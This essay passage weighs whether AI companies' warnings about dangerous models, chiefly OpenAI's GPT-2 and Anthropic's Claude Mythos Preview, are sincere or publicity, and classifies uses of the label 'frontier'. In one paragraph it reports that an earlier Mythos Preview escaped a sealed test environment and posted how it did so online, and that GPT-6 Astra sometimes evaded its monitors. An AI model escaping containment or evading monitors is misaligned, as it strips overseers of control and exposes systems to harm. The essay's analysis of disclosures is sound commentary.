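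In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes the GPT-2 and Mythos episodes as the same routine of "Scare, hype, release." About two months after its warning about Mythos, Anthropic added some guardrails and put the model on sale. Marcus also points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the GPT-2 announcement before they founded Anthropic.

The overlap in staff doesn't settle much, since people who sincerely worried about misuse in 2019 would probably still worry in 2026. The later release doesn't prove the warning was a bluff either, because Anthropic had planned from the start to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and then make models like Mythos widely available. Marcus adds that Anthropic's valuation rose after the warning but gives no evidence that the warning caused the increase.

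### Advertisement or costly admission

A warning about a dangerous capability has effects on both sides of a developer's accounts.

| Effect on the developer | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | None, because OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models | About two months of general sales |
| Money spent | Staff time for studies and partnerships | $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in usage credits |
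| Publicity | Wide coverage, with a job advertisement attached | Wide coverage of a skill that security teams want to buy |
| Access to officials | Testimony to Congress | Private meetings in Washington, according to Marcus |

A warning can also draw scrutiny from regulators, trigger the company's own safety rules, and give a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew about the danger. Rivals may use any resulting delay to catch up.

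A company's warning that its model is dangerous is good evidence of sincerity only if holding the model back costs more than the publicity is worth. Otherwise, the company could profit from giving the same warning about a harmless model. Holding its model back in 2019 cost OpenAI almost nothing, so its warning was very weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave up real sales in 2026, but outsiders don't know how many, and it gave up fewer if it lacked the chips to serve everyone anyway.

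The usage credits are also weaker evidence than they seem. Customers would have paid $100 million for them, but Anthropic pays only the cost of the computing. The credits also let large companies get used to a product. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Findings that third parties can confirm are better evidence. The maintainers of OpenBSD can check whether a 27-year-old flaw exists without having access to Mythos or trusting Anthropic. Nobody could check OpenAI's 2019 fear of fake news that way. A total of "thousands" is harder to confirm until the developers of the affected software have seen the reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had separately noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly become useful, which supports the general trend but not the specific claims about Mythos.

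It also matters whether the admission helps to sell anything. Skill at finding software flaws is dangerous, but customers will also pay for it. Few customers want a model that escapes from a sealed test environment and posts details of how it did so on public websites, as an earlier version of Mythos Preview did, according to Anthropic's system card. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors is similar. Bender might still call these disclosures "unsubstantiated claims of power", since a model that escapes sounds powerful. But a company that only wanted to advertise could have chosen claims less likely to worry its customers about security.

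A restriction is also more convincing if the company has stated in advance what would end it and outsiders can see whether that has happened. Anthropic made better safeguards the condition for ending its restriction, but didn't say how good they had to be. OpenAI's delays to GPT-6 Astra had the same weakness.

A warning can be sincere and still be excellent advertising. Simon Willison, a developer quoted by The Decoder, called such warnings a great way to build buzz but thought Anthropic's caution was probably warranted. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likewise finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in a decision that may have been justified. The most plausible reading of the Mythos announcement is that Anthropic had good evidence of a danger and also a commercial interest in publicizing it.

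### Telling marketing from judgement

A label can be a matter of judgment without being promotional. A doctor may call a patient frail without using a formula, but she can give reasons, a colleague can dispute them, and she earns nothing by choosing that word. A label is marketing when the speaker chooses it for its effect on buyers, investors or officials, and would drop it if that effect changed.

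| Use of "frontier" | Who applies it | What it mostly is |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a new model "frontier" in launch publicity | Developer | Marketing, even if the model does lead |
| GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" | OpenAI | Judgement, with published results but an unclear comparison |
| GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" | OpenAI | Judgement without published evidence, in reply to criticism |
| Doubtful cases under the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Judgement by an interested party |
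| Sexton's list of seven models | Think tank | Judgement |
| "Covered frontier model" in the executive order | Director of the National Security Agency | Judgement, with the help of a classified test |
| "Frontier model" in the state laws | Developer at first, then the authorities | Measurement of training compute |

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a mixture, because it rests on a published rule but also gives a company standing.

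GPT-4.1 is the hardest case to classify, because OpenAI would have made the same public statement whether it was reporting an honest expert judgement or trying to avoid scrutiny.
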